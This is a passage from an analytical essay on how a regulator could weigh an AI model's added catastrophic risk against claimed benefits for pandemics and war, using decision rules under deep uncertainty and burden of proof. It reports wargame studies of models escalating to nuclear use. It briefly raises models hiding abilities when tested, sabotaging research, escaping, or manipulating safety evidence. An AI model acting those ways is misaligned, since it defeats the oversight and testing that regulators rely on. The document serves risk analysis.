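Payne's most useful finding for a regulator is that GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was cautious and lost every time. When it knew the game would soon end, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that looks restrained in one safety test may not be restrained in a crisis with an ultimatum.

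*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) used a different method and got different results. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

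Payne counted games, each with many turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, so the 95% and the 2% aren't directly comparable. But both studies tested GPT-5.2, and they give very different impressions of it. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use, in up to 22% of answers for one model.

Small changes to the question also changed the advice. On average across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack when the country was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The inconsistency is harder to excuse when only the order of the options changed. Across five such runs, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but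 not in others. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

These experiments do not closely resemble real decisions by states. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. None of the four main studies gave human advisers the same exercise for comparison. Their results are grade 3 evidence about how models behave in games and questionnaires, but do not measure whether a government with AI advisers is more likely to go to war.

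A better experiment would give teams of former officials the same simulated crisis and randomly assign an AI adviser to half the teams. Researchers could then compare how often each group reached a settlement. The officials would still know that nobody could die, but the experiment would at least measure human decisions.

### AI as a mediator

The evidence that AI can help people agree is more encouraging. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. In small groups, they wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a statement it predicted the whole group would support. The members criticised the draft, and the system revised it.

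Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. Because this was a controlled experiment with real disagreements, it is stronger evidence than a simulation in which models talk to each other. But unlike states in a conflict, the participants had no armies, no reason to hide their strength, and nothing to lose if the others later changed their minds.

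Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models to find common ground among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Their 2025 paper reports that at least 84% of participants on both sides supported each of the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. However, the participants already worked for peace and lacked the power to end the war, and the study had no comparison group.

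Neither experiment tested the main causes of war in Fearon's account. If two governments each told an AI mediator the least they would accept, and the mediator announced only whether a deal was possible, each would still gain by exaggerating its minimum, as in ordinary talks. They would also have to trust a system probably built by a company in one of their countries or in an ally's. And if South is about to become much stronger, even a well-drafted agreement will not bind it.

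Much of this help can also be had without building more powerful general models. The Habermas Machine used a version of Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind announced in 2022. Software that finds missile sites in satellite images does not have to be a general model. The fear of falling behind, by contrast, comes from the race to build the most powerful systems. A regulator could support mediation and verification without approving the developer's new model.

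### Doubt about the sign

The regulator does not know whether the model's overall effect on war is helpful or harmful, whereas with vaccines she mainly had to ask how much an AI-designed vaccine would help. The developer's claim fails Hansson's test of alternative effects, because each way the model could promote peace has a plausible counterpart that leads to war, and no study has compared the two.

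A discount cannot solve this problem, because whether the regulator counts a quarter of the developer's one point or none of it, she does not allow for the possibility that the model makes war more likely.

The developer put the background risk of war at five points over twenty years, with an even chance that AI would cut it by two-fifths, or two points. If the regulator instead sees a 20% chance of that cut, a 40% chance of no effect and a 40% chance that AI raises the risk by two points, the expected effect is an increase of 0.4 points. The table keeps the developer's other figures, with one point of added risk and one point of benefit for pandemics.

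| Treatment of the war claim | Effect on war risk (points) | Net change from the release (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it in full | −1 | −1 |
| Count a quarter of it | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Count none of it | 0 | 0 |
| Allow for harm as well as benefit | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The regulator's probabilities are invented, and slightly more optimistic ones would make the last row negative. The evidence is too weak to show which are right.

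Shrinkage has a similar limit. Suppose a study estimates that AI would cut the risk of war by 40%, with an error of 40 points, and the regulator's prior is no effect on average, with a spread of 20 points. The adjusted estimate is a cut of 8%. Because her prior is centered on zero, shrinkage cannot turn an estimated benefit into an estimated harm. But the formula also gives the adjusted estimate's error, about 18 points, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance that AI makes war more likely. She should report that chance along with the 8%.

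### What peace could offset

Even if AI made war less likely, the effect on existential risk might be small. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 a century, so eliminating it would offset only 0.1 percentage points of added AI risk over a century, or about 0.02 points over twenty years, a fiftieth of what the developer's model adds.

This cap applies only to the benefit. AI could also raise the risk from nuclear war tenfold, to one percentage point per century. When it is unclear whether AI would raise or lower a risk, and the background risk is low, the possible harm can be much larger than the possible benefit.

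The strongest reason to raise the cap is that war can make other catastrophes more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite great-power war as an example of an existential risk factor, since it could push states to develop more dangerous weapons even if the war did not threaten humanity's survival. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that about a tenth of existential risk this century would disappear if people knew the great powers would not fight each other. He put the total at one in six, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, or 0.33 points over twenty years.

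That is more than sixteen times his figure for nuclear war, but only a third of the developer's added risk. AI would have to end great-power war entirely to reduce risk by that much. Some of the 1.7 points is risk from AI itself, because countries at war might build dangerous systems in a hurry, and the regulator may already have included that danger in the added risk.

### Wars that humanity would survive

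Most wars, including the two world wars, do not threaten human extinction. Preventing one could save tens of millions of lives but would barely change estimates of existential risk. A separate estimate should therefore compare the expected deaths that AI might prevent by averting such wars with the expected deaths from recoverable disasters it might cause.

As an illustration, if we use the developer's 5% risk of a major war over twenty years and assume that such a war would kill 50 million people, the expected toll is 2.5 million deaths. On average, AI would save a million lives if it cut the probability of war by two-fifths, and cause a million more deaths if it raised the probability by the same amount.

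The severity of wars matters as much as their number. If AI halved the chance of a major war but made each one three times as deadly, the expected death toll would rise from 2.5 million to 3.75 million. A developer could then truthfully say that its model made war less likely, even though expected deaths had risen.

Smaller conflicts are the best place to look for evidence on whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war. Major wars are too rare to compare, but ceasefires begin and collapse every year. International monitors could use AI to watch for violations in randomly chosen districts and rely on their usual methods in the rest, then compare how long the fighting stopped. If it stopped for longer in the districts with AI, that would support the claim that AI helps enforce local truces. It would be little evidence about whether a nuclear power would attack a rival that was about to pull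 ahead in AI.

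## Deciding when the net change has no reliable number

The evidence on pandemics, cyber attacks and war doesn't give the regulator one reliable figure for the net change in risk. She faces *deep uncertainty*, meaning that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) cites a definition that covers cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not rank them by likelihood, and cases where they know only that they do not know.

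Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists estimates of the probability that advanced AI leads to human extinction, from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also found sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, but it did not cover how well any countermeasure would work.

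A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. If the evidence does not single out one number, the regulator can use a *credence interval*, the range of probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence. Philosophers compare this to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability and nobody can show that the others are wrong. The interval does not show which probabilities are more likely to be right.

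Suppose her advisers estimate that a new model would add 0.5 to 5 percentage points of risk over twenty years and remove 0 to 4 points.

### When danger and protection rise together

If any figure for the danger can be combined with any figure for the protection, the net change ranges from −3.5 points (0.5 added, 4 removed) to +5 points (5 added, none removed). The regulator then cannot tell whether releasing the model would make people safer.

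But many of these combinations are hard to believe. The best case requires a model strong enough to prevent pandemics and wars but too weak to help anyone start either. Much of the uncertainty about both figures comes from not knowing how capable the model will be and how many people will use it. The same skills in biology and software often serve both attack and defence. If the model turns out to be weak, it will probably do little harm or good.

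Suppose both figures rise steadily with the model's capability.

| Capability | Risk added (points) | Risk removed (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Middling | 2.75 | 2 | +0.75 |
| Strong | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The net change now ranges only from +0.5 to +1, so the regulator knows that the release would make people less safe, even though she has learned nothing more about the danger or the protection.

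This conclusion holds only if the two figures are closely linked. If a weak model removed just over half a point of risk instead of none, releasing it would be beneficial. Protection might also increase sooner than danger as models improve. If a middling model removed 3.5 points of risk while adding 2.75, releasing it would lower the risk by 0.75 points. That could happen if designing a good vaccine took only moderate ability and the worst dangers required much more.

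Differences between institutions move danger and protection in opposite directions, because a government that supervises AI well may both prevent more accidents and distribute vaccines faster. If the quality of institutions were the main unknown, the net change could again fall anywhere from −3.5 to +5, and extreme results would be more likely than if the two figures were unrelated. The regulator therefore has to ask whether she is less sure about the model or about the institutions that will use it.

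Restricting access can reduce a model's added risk by more than it reduces the protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving the model only to vetted laboratories and security teams keeps a quarter of the protection but only a tenth of the added risk. A strong model would then add 0.5 points of risk and remove 1, for a net reduction of 0.5. A middling model would reduce risk by about 0.2 points, and a weak one would raise it by 0.05. The same estimates that rule out a full release therefore support restricted access, unless the model is very weak.

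### Decision rules that disagree

If the two figures are independent, the regulator's choice depends on her decision rule. The table compares full release, restricted access and refusal. Refusal scores zero because she measures the other options against it. The last three rows give the share of all combinations of danger and protection in which each option meets a target.

| Rule | Full release | Restricted access | Refusal | Choice |
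|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint expected value | +0.75 | −0.2 | 0 | Restricted access |
| Least bad worst case | +5 | +0.5 | 0 | Refusal |
| Three-quarters weight on the best case, a quarter on the worst | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0 | Full release |
| Robust satisficing: risk does not rise | 34% | 73% | 100% | Refusal |
| Robust satisficing: risk falls by at least a quarter of a point | 29% | 48% | 0% | Restricted access |
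| Robust satisficing: risk falls by at least one point | 17% | 0% | 0% | Full release |

**Midpoint expected value.** The regulator takes the middle of each range, 2.75 points added and 2 removed, and calculates as if these were the true figures. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the philosopher John Broome recommends a similar approach to climate policy, in which policymakers make the best estimates they can and maximise expected value.

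Using the midpoint requires an assumption about how likely each figure is. If the regulator thinks that an added risk of 0.5 to 1 point is as likely as one of 2.5 to 5, because each is a doubling, the average added risk falls from 2.75 to about 1.95 points. A full release then lowers the risk by 0.05 points instead of raising it by 0.75. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the further worry that a policy that is best on one guess may be disastrous on other estimates the evidence allows.

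The **least bad worst case** rule favours refusal, but scoring refusal as zero leaves out refusal's own worst case. Suppose AI would certainly remove a fifth of the background risk, but nobody knows whether that risk is 0 points or 20. If it is 20, refusing leaves people with all 20 points, while releasing the model leaves 16 and adds up to 5, for a total of as much as 21. Refusal still has the better worst case, but by one point instead of the five it leads by when it is scored as zero.

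**A weighted mix of best and worst.** Under the *Hurwicz* rule, the regulator chooses how much weight to give the best case. In this example, she refuses if that weight is below about 34%, restricts access if it is between 34% and 64%, and allows a full release if it is higher. Evidence can't determine the right weight, because the weight expresses how cautious she wants to be. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule and the worst-case rule depend on the most extreme estimates and ignore the moderate ones.

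In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose **robust satisficing**, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. The choice depends on the target. A regulator who wants to avoid making matters worse should refuse the release, but one who considers today's background risk intolerable and insists on lowering it by a full point should allow the release, even though it meets that target in only 17% of the combinations.

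Counting combinations also seems to bring back the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out, because it gives every combination equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the evidence supports no single correct probability, the committee members are not rival candidates for it, so counting them is not the same as saying how likely each is to be right. They are not sure this will persuade readers, and they think the objection is harder to avoid when the method counts possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

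They also give a reason to count how often an option is good enough instead of how often it is best. Restricted access is the best option in about 46% of the combinations and refusal in about 28%. But if the regulator adds a second, nearly identical restricted-access scheme, the two may split that share, as similar candidates split the vote in an election. Each would be best in about 23% of the combinations, and refusal would be best most often. Counting every acceptable option in each combination avoids this problem.

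Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed Robust Decision Making, a way of applying such rules. They simulate many possible futures, find the assumptions that make a policy fail, and use those findings to improve the policy. In one climate study, Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. The combined policy did better when serious climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely. A regulator could use the same method to find out which facts would make an AI release safe.

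### Which estimates the rules penalise

The worst-case rule penalises uncertainty about both danger and protection. For a full release, it raises the added risk by 2.25 points from its midpoint and lowers the protection by 2 points, which changes the net from +0.75 to +5. The Hurwicz rule applies a milder version of both penalties if the worst case has more than half the weight, but if the best case has more than half, wider ranges make the release look better.

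The midpoint rule does not penalise either estimate for being uncertain. If the range for protection were −2 to +6 points instead of 0 to 4, to allow for the possibility that AI makes other dangers worse, the midpoint would still be 2. Under robust satisficing, uncertainty usually counts against a release when the target is easy to meet, but it can count in the release's favour when the target is hard.

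None of these rules discounts only the protective benefit for having speculative evidence. A regulator would be doing so if she gave the benefit no credit but counted the added risk at its midpoint, for a net change of +2.75. That is reasonable only if the evidence for the added risk is better. For pandemics, the evidence for each was of similar quality, so she would have to apply the same standard to both.

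### Do unknown effects cancel out?

These ranges cover only the effects that someone has thought of. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of the other effects defeats consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. Many acts change which people are later born, and everything those people do is then a consequence of the act. We can foresee only a tiny fraction of an act's effects, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever know whether we are acting rightly, yet we plainly do know that some acts, such as Hitler's, were wrong.

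The reply in the notes is that a life we can save does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) answers on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we don't know most of their distant effects.

Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* that the unknown good and bad effects that actually occur probably do not cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be about 80 times as large as any one of them.

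The *expected* effects can still cancel. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her might lead, through a chain of chance meetings, to the birth of a murderous dictator, but so might walking past her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely to do so than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless, because the two possibilities deserve equal probability and so cancel in the calculation.

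The argument fails in cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to think one option's further effects are better, different reasons to think the other's are, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children also affects the future size of the population. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and this effect might outweigh the benefit to the children themselves.

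AI's effect on war has the same structure. Better monitoring of arms treaties could make peace more stable, while fear of a rival's lead could provoke an attack. The two mechanisms work differently, and nothing about them suggests that they are equally strong. Someone who assumes that they cancel is estimating their combined effect at exactly zero. If a regulator thinks the combined effect could be anywhere from −2 to +2 points, her range for the net change, which was −3.5 to +5, has to widen to −5.5 to +7.

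This uncertainty is different from a tie. If two options were exactly equal, making one 0.1 points safer would settle the choice. Here, a safeguard that lowers the model's net change by 0.1 points shifts the original range to −3.6 to +4.9, and the regulator is still unsure whether to release the model.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Greaves is tentative about how deep the problem goes. She points out that people choosing a job and governments deciding whether to raise taxes face similar uncertainty, and that most learn to live with it.

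The regulator still has to choose, because refusing or postponing the release also has consequences. Greaves considers a lenient rule that permits any option unless another beats it on every reasonable estimate. In the independent case, this rule permits release, restricted access and refusal. A strict rule permits an option only if no other beats it on any reasonable estimate. It permits none of the three, so the regulator can't use either rule to choose between them.

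Another essay called *Cluelessness* argues that impartial concern for everyone's good gives us no justified preference between any two actions, but denies that this makes everything we do meaningless. A regulator also has duties that don't depend on forecasting the distant future, such as obeying the law and protecting people who have not consented to a risk.

### What waiting can achieve

She may be able to postpone the choice until she knows more. If we set restricted access aside and weight every combination in the independent case equally, a full release lowers the risk in about a third of the combinations, by an average of 1.2 points within that third. If tests could reveal both figures exactly, she could allow the release only in those cases. Averaged over all the combinations, the risk would then be 0.4 points lower than if she refused outright.

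Real tests reveal less, so 0.4 points is an upper limit. If danger and protection rise together as in the first table, the tests have no value for this decision, because she would refuse the release whatever they showed. She should therefore first fund research into whether they do, for instance by testing several models of different strengths on both attack and defence.

Delaying a decision produces information only if someone uses the time to gather it, for instance by repeating the trial of laboratory beginners with newer models. Some facts emerge only once people use a system. The regulator can learn these by granting access in stages. She states in advance which results would lead her to widen or withdraw access, then admits a few users. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A small first stage is also unlikely to reveal a harm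 that occurs once in a thousand years of use.

If restricted access can provide the separable benefits, she should usually take them first, which also changes the later decision about full release. On the invented figures, restricted access provides a quarter of the protection with a tenth of the danger. Opening the model to everyone would then add about 2.5 points of risk at the midpoint and remove only 1.5, a net increase of one point. The earlier calculation gave full release a smaller net increase, 0.75 points, because it included protection that people could get more safely through restricted access.

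Gan describes a pause in which a company spends up to a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then resumes its original development schedule, delayed by the length of the pause. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so after a full year's pause the same development work needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can keep using the rest for safety.

In Gan's main scenario, this plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he supposes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in his main scenario at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as he supposes, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough and the loss would be 4.1%, so better evidence would reduce what customers give up for safety. The 8% depends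 on the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75%, and Gan notes that other forecasters give much lower figures. A lower estimate would not change the 69%, because his ceiling on the monthly risk would fall in proportion.

Some measures are worthwhile over most of the range. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) varied the risk of extinction from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could eliminate from none to all. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was worthwhile in most cases, even without counting future generations. The exceptions were mainly cases where the risk was low and the spending did little to reduce it. Jones assumes that people will build AI anyway, so his result supports safety research but doesn't show whether to allow a release.

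### The cost of delay

Delay harms people if the model would have protected them. Suppose the model's effects would be spread evenly over the twenty years, so that a two-year wait loses a tenth of them. In the combinations where a full release helps, the wait gives up an average of 0.12 percentage points of risk reduction. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, that is roughly 900,000 expected deaths. In the combination where release helps most, the loss is 0.35 points. If a pandemic strikes during the wait, the protection comes too late. A permanent refusal loses the whole benefit.

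Waiting may also let a less careful rival take the lead, and AI systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start adds a risk of about 1.8%, which is small because the early systems are comparatively safe. A pause near the end would come too late to prevent much of the danger that had already built up.

Other benefits strengthen the case against waiting. Jones reports that in his earlier work, people may be right to accept relatively large risks to get AI if it reduces deaths from ordinary causes. But he also cites work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if the harm it might do is irreversible. Extinction is such a harm, while a delayed release would still give people most of a model's benefit.

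A regulator can use Binder's timing rule to decide when to stop waiting only if she knows how fast safety is improving and how large the other dangers are. Without those figures, she can set a date in advance and name the tests that the developer and independent researchers must finish by then. If it is still unclear on that date whether the AI would raise or lower overall risk, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

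## Who has to prove what

Suppose the date the regulator set has arrived, and the net change could still be anywhere from −3.5 to +5 percentage points. That range doesn't establish whether the model makes people safer or less safe, so the outcome depends on who had to prove it. The regulator refuses the release if the developer had to show that its model makes people safer, but the developer goes ahead if she had to show that the model makes them less safe.

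A *burden of proof* is a rule that sets who must produce evidence, what standard the evidence must meet, and what happens if they fail. Familiar rules differ on all three points.

| Decision | Who must produce evidence | Standard | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicting a defendant | The prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant goes free |
| Selling a new medicine in the United States | The manufacturer | Controlled trials showing that it works, and evidence that it is safe | The manufacturer cannot sell it |
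| Banning an existing chemical under the American law of 1976 | The regulator | An unreasonable risk | The chemical stays on sale |

Requiring evidence of safety has little effect if developers can go ahead when the evidence falls short. Häggström recalls that physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and, in a report dated 1946, concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project had already tested the bomb in July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and released it despite saying that further research was needed.

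Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high. If danger and protection are independent, a full release lowers the risk in 34% of the combinations considered earlier and raises it in 66%. Suppose the regulator treats those shares as probabilities. If the standard is "more likely than not", she refuses the release whoever bears the burden, because the release is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it. If the standard is 90%, neither side can meet it, so whoever bears the burden loses.

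### Why developers might bear the burden

Häggström wants developers to bear the burden of proof because they impose the risk on other people and, unlike the taxi driver in his example, have not asked permission. He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and says nothing like this exists at present. He does not want to give every person a veto, which would stop nearly all large engineering projects.

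Developers also hold most of the information. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that outsiders can hardly verify a company's safety claims when its testing and internal rules are secret. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some contractors' conversations with its models without biological filters. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic itself had missed the gap for eleven months. A regulator who had to prove the danger from outside would have had little chance of finding the gap.

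The burden of proof affects what developers choose to find out. A company that may release its model unless someone else proves it dangerous has little reason to run a test that might prove it. But a harsh penalty for finding danger can have the same effect. GovAI reports the criticism that Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. An outside body that judged the tests would have less reason to avoid finding danger.

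Developers also gain from proceeding, while others share the harm. For ordinary harms, courts can correct this afterwards by making a careless company pay. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself by saying its rivals were just as careless. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that complying with a future federal AI law should not by itself protect developers from liability under state law.

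Lawsuits can deter or repair harm only if somebody survives to bring them and the company can pay. A global catastrophe would cost far more than any AI company owns. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. If payment afterwards cannot deter or repair a harm, the demand for evidence has to come before the decision.

### The precautionary principle

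Many environmental agreements contain a *precautionary principle*, a rule for acting on a threat before the science is settled. The versions differ greatly. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but it does not say who must prove what. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

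The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a defensible core in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He supports choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under certain conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- People care little about what they might gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in ways that nobody could accept.
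- The threats are realistic and not merely imaginable.

Releasing a slightly better chatbot with some realistic chance of causing a catastrophe might meet all four conditions. A model that could prevent pandemics fits them less easily, because people care a great deal about that benefit, and refusing the model could also end in disaster. A credible protective benefit can therefore take a decision outside Gardiner's rule. If developers did not need evidence of the benefit, any of them could escape the rule by claiming one.

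In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. Regulation creates risks too, so a rule against taking even unproven risks also forbids regulation. For example, a regulator following this rule could not approve an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic, but she could not refuse it either if the model might also stop one.

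Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution must be *consistent*, meaning that the standard of evidence used to justify it must not also rule it out. Among consistent precautions, regulators should prefer the least costly. The paralysis that Sunstein describes arises when regulators accept a bare possibility as a reason to act. If they require laboratory results before counting a threat, many of the opposing possibilities no longer count.

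Steel's test does not favour a permanent ban on models with strong biological abilities. Laboratory results suggest that such models could help plan an attack, but also that AI can help design a vaccine, so the standard of evidence that supports the ban also supports a case against it. Restricted access is easier to defend because it keeps some of the protection and has fewer drawbacks.

### When a demand for proof becomes a ban

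Refusing a developer permission can also harm people, as Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery shows. If the developer fails to prove its case, it loses revenue, but patients and people caught in a pandemic may die. They have no more control over the developer's tests than the people the model endangers do.

Another objection is that nobody knows how to prove an advanced model safe, so requiring literal proof would amount to a ban. Häggström's own criticisms of safety testing support this. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users keep finding new abilities for months after release. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model inside the company before they know whether running it is safe.

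Häggström accepts this consequence and thinks the leading companies should stop building ever more powerful systems while they cannot give meaningful guarantees. But someone who expects large protective benefits from AI could answer that a standard no developer can meet gives none of them a reason to do better than the others.

A rule about public release also comes too late for some dangers, because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses an unreleased model heavily for coding and other work. If such a model could sabotage research or escape from the company, the developer would need to produce evidence before its own staff relied on it.

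A government might soften the demand for proof by accepting a long safety document instead. That could favour large companies with the staff to write one, or reward developers for proving something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear operators followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts about safety. An outside expert who can question the developer and see its data is a better safeguard than a longer document.

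### Setting the standard by the cost of each mistake

Regulators seldom require certainty. A clinical trial leaves some chance that a medicine is useless or harmful, and officials decide how much chance to accept. The regulator can do the same by comparing the two mistakes she might make. Let *p* be the probability that the release lowers the overall risk. She should approve it if:

*p* > cost of wrongly approving ÷ (cost of wrongly approving + cost of wrongly refusing)

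In the independent case, allowing a release that turns out harmful raises the risk by an average of 1.74 points, and blocking one that would have turned out helpful forgoes an average reduction of 1.17 points, if nobody can correct the mistake. If the regulator can reverse her decision after two of the twenty years, the effect of either mistake is about a tenth as large.

| Which mistake she can correct after two years | Cost of wrongly approving (points) | Cost of wrongly refusing (points) | Probability required |
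|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.74 | 1.17 | 60% |
| Only a wrong refusal | 1.74 | 0.12 | 94% |
| Only a wrong approval | 0.17 | 1.17 | 13% |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.12 | 60% |

The release of an open-weight model usually belongs in the row that requires 94%, because nobody can recall the model, while a government can reconsider a refusal. A trial with vetted users belongs in the row that requires 13% if the only alternative is a permanent ban. The release in the example has a 34% chance of lowering the risk, so it meets only the lowest standard, 13%. Doubling the harm from a wrong approval would also raise the required probability, from 60% to 75% if neither a wrong approval nor a wrong refusal could be corrected.

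The low standard for a reversible release assumes that somebody will notice the harm and withdraw the model before a catastrophe. Monitoring may make this possible when dangers build up slowly, but it may not when the danger is a single engineered epidemic. In that case the regulator should treat the approval as irreversible, even if she has the legal power to withdraw it.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry also raise the standard as the danger grows. While sabotage by an AI system is merely plausible, a developer's argument that it will not happen can be fairly simple and can rest on what the system cannot do. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the safety analysis, the developer should also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. These recommendations cover only evidence of danger.

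A fair rule would require evidence for benefits as well as risks. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a medicine is both safe and effective. Similarly, an AI developer that wants credit for preventing pandemics could have to support that claim with evidence as strong as the regulator requires to show danger. A developer that claims no protective benefit wouldn't need this evidence, but it would have to show that the added risk is acceptable without such a benefit.

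The same standard of proof can be harder to meet for benefits than for risks. Before anyone outside the company uses a model, its developer can test whether it helps plan an attack, but the developer cannot learn how hospitals would use it until some hospitals have it. Requiring field evidence of protection before allowing any access would therefore rule out some real benefits. Outbreak drills and small trials with vetted users can supply part of that evidence at much lower risk than a full release.

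### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

Aaronson's 2% *Faust parameter* is another way to set a standard. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts that risk of extinction partly because he hopes AI will remove other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for the risk he would accept, saying only that it would be far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

A Faust parameter is the risk of extinction one person would accept, and someone who would accept 2% has no obvious authority to accept it for a neighbour who would accept only 0.1%. The parameter also has to be defined either per release or for a series of releases. Häggström warns that a 2% risk at every release adds up to a better-than-even chance of extinction by the thirty-fifth. If 2% is the limit for all 35 combined, each may add only about 0.06%.

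Häggström's warning assumes that each release carries a separate 2% risk. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the industry's training methods are badly flawed. If they are, each release has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, the releases are harmless. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the total risk can never exceed 10%, however many releases follow. After ten safe releases, the next one carries a risk of only about 0.24%.

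This more hopeful calculation depends on later models being like earlier ones. New models are usually more capable, and a flaw that did no harm in a weak system may be fatal in a strong one. Ten safe releases would then be weak evidence that the eleventh is safe. A developer that wants credit for a good safety record should explain why the record applies to the new model.

The protective benefit in Aaronson's argument has a limit that does not depend on any of this. In Ord's table, the dangers other than AI add up to about nine percentage points of risk over the century. If each release carries a 2% risk, the accumulated risk from AI reaches 9.6% at the fifth release. From then on, the risk AI adds would exceed its protective benefit even if it had removed every other danger.

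A developer also cannot count the same protection again for each release. In the running example, the background risk from pandemics and war is nine points over twenty years. The developer's first model adds one point and removes two, or about 22% of the background. Suppose that every later model also adds one point and removes 22% of the remaining danger.

| Release | Risk added (points) | Risk removed (points) | Net change from this release (points) | Net change so far (points) |
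|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 1.56 | −0.56 | −1.56 |
| Third | 1 | 1.21 | −0.21 | −1.77 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.94 | +0.06 | −1.71 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0.73 | +0.27 | −1.44 |

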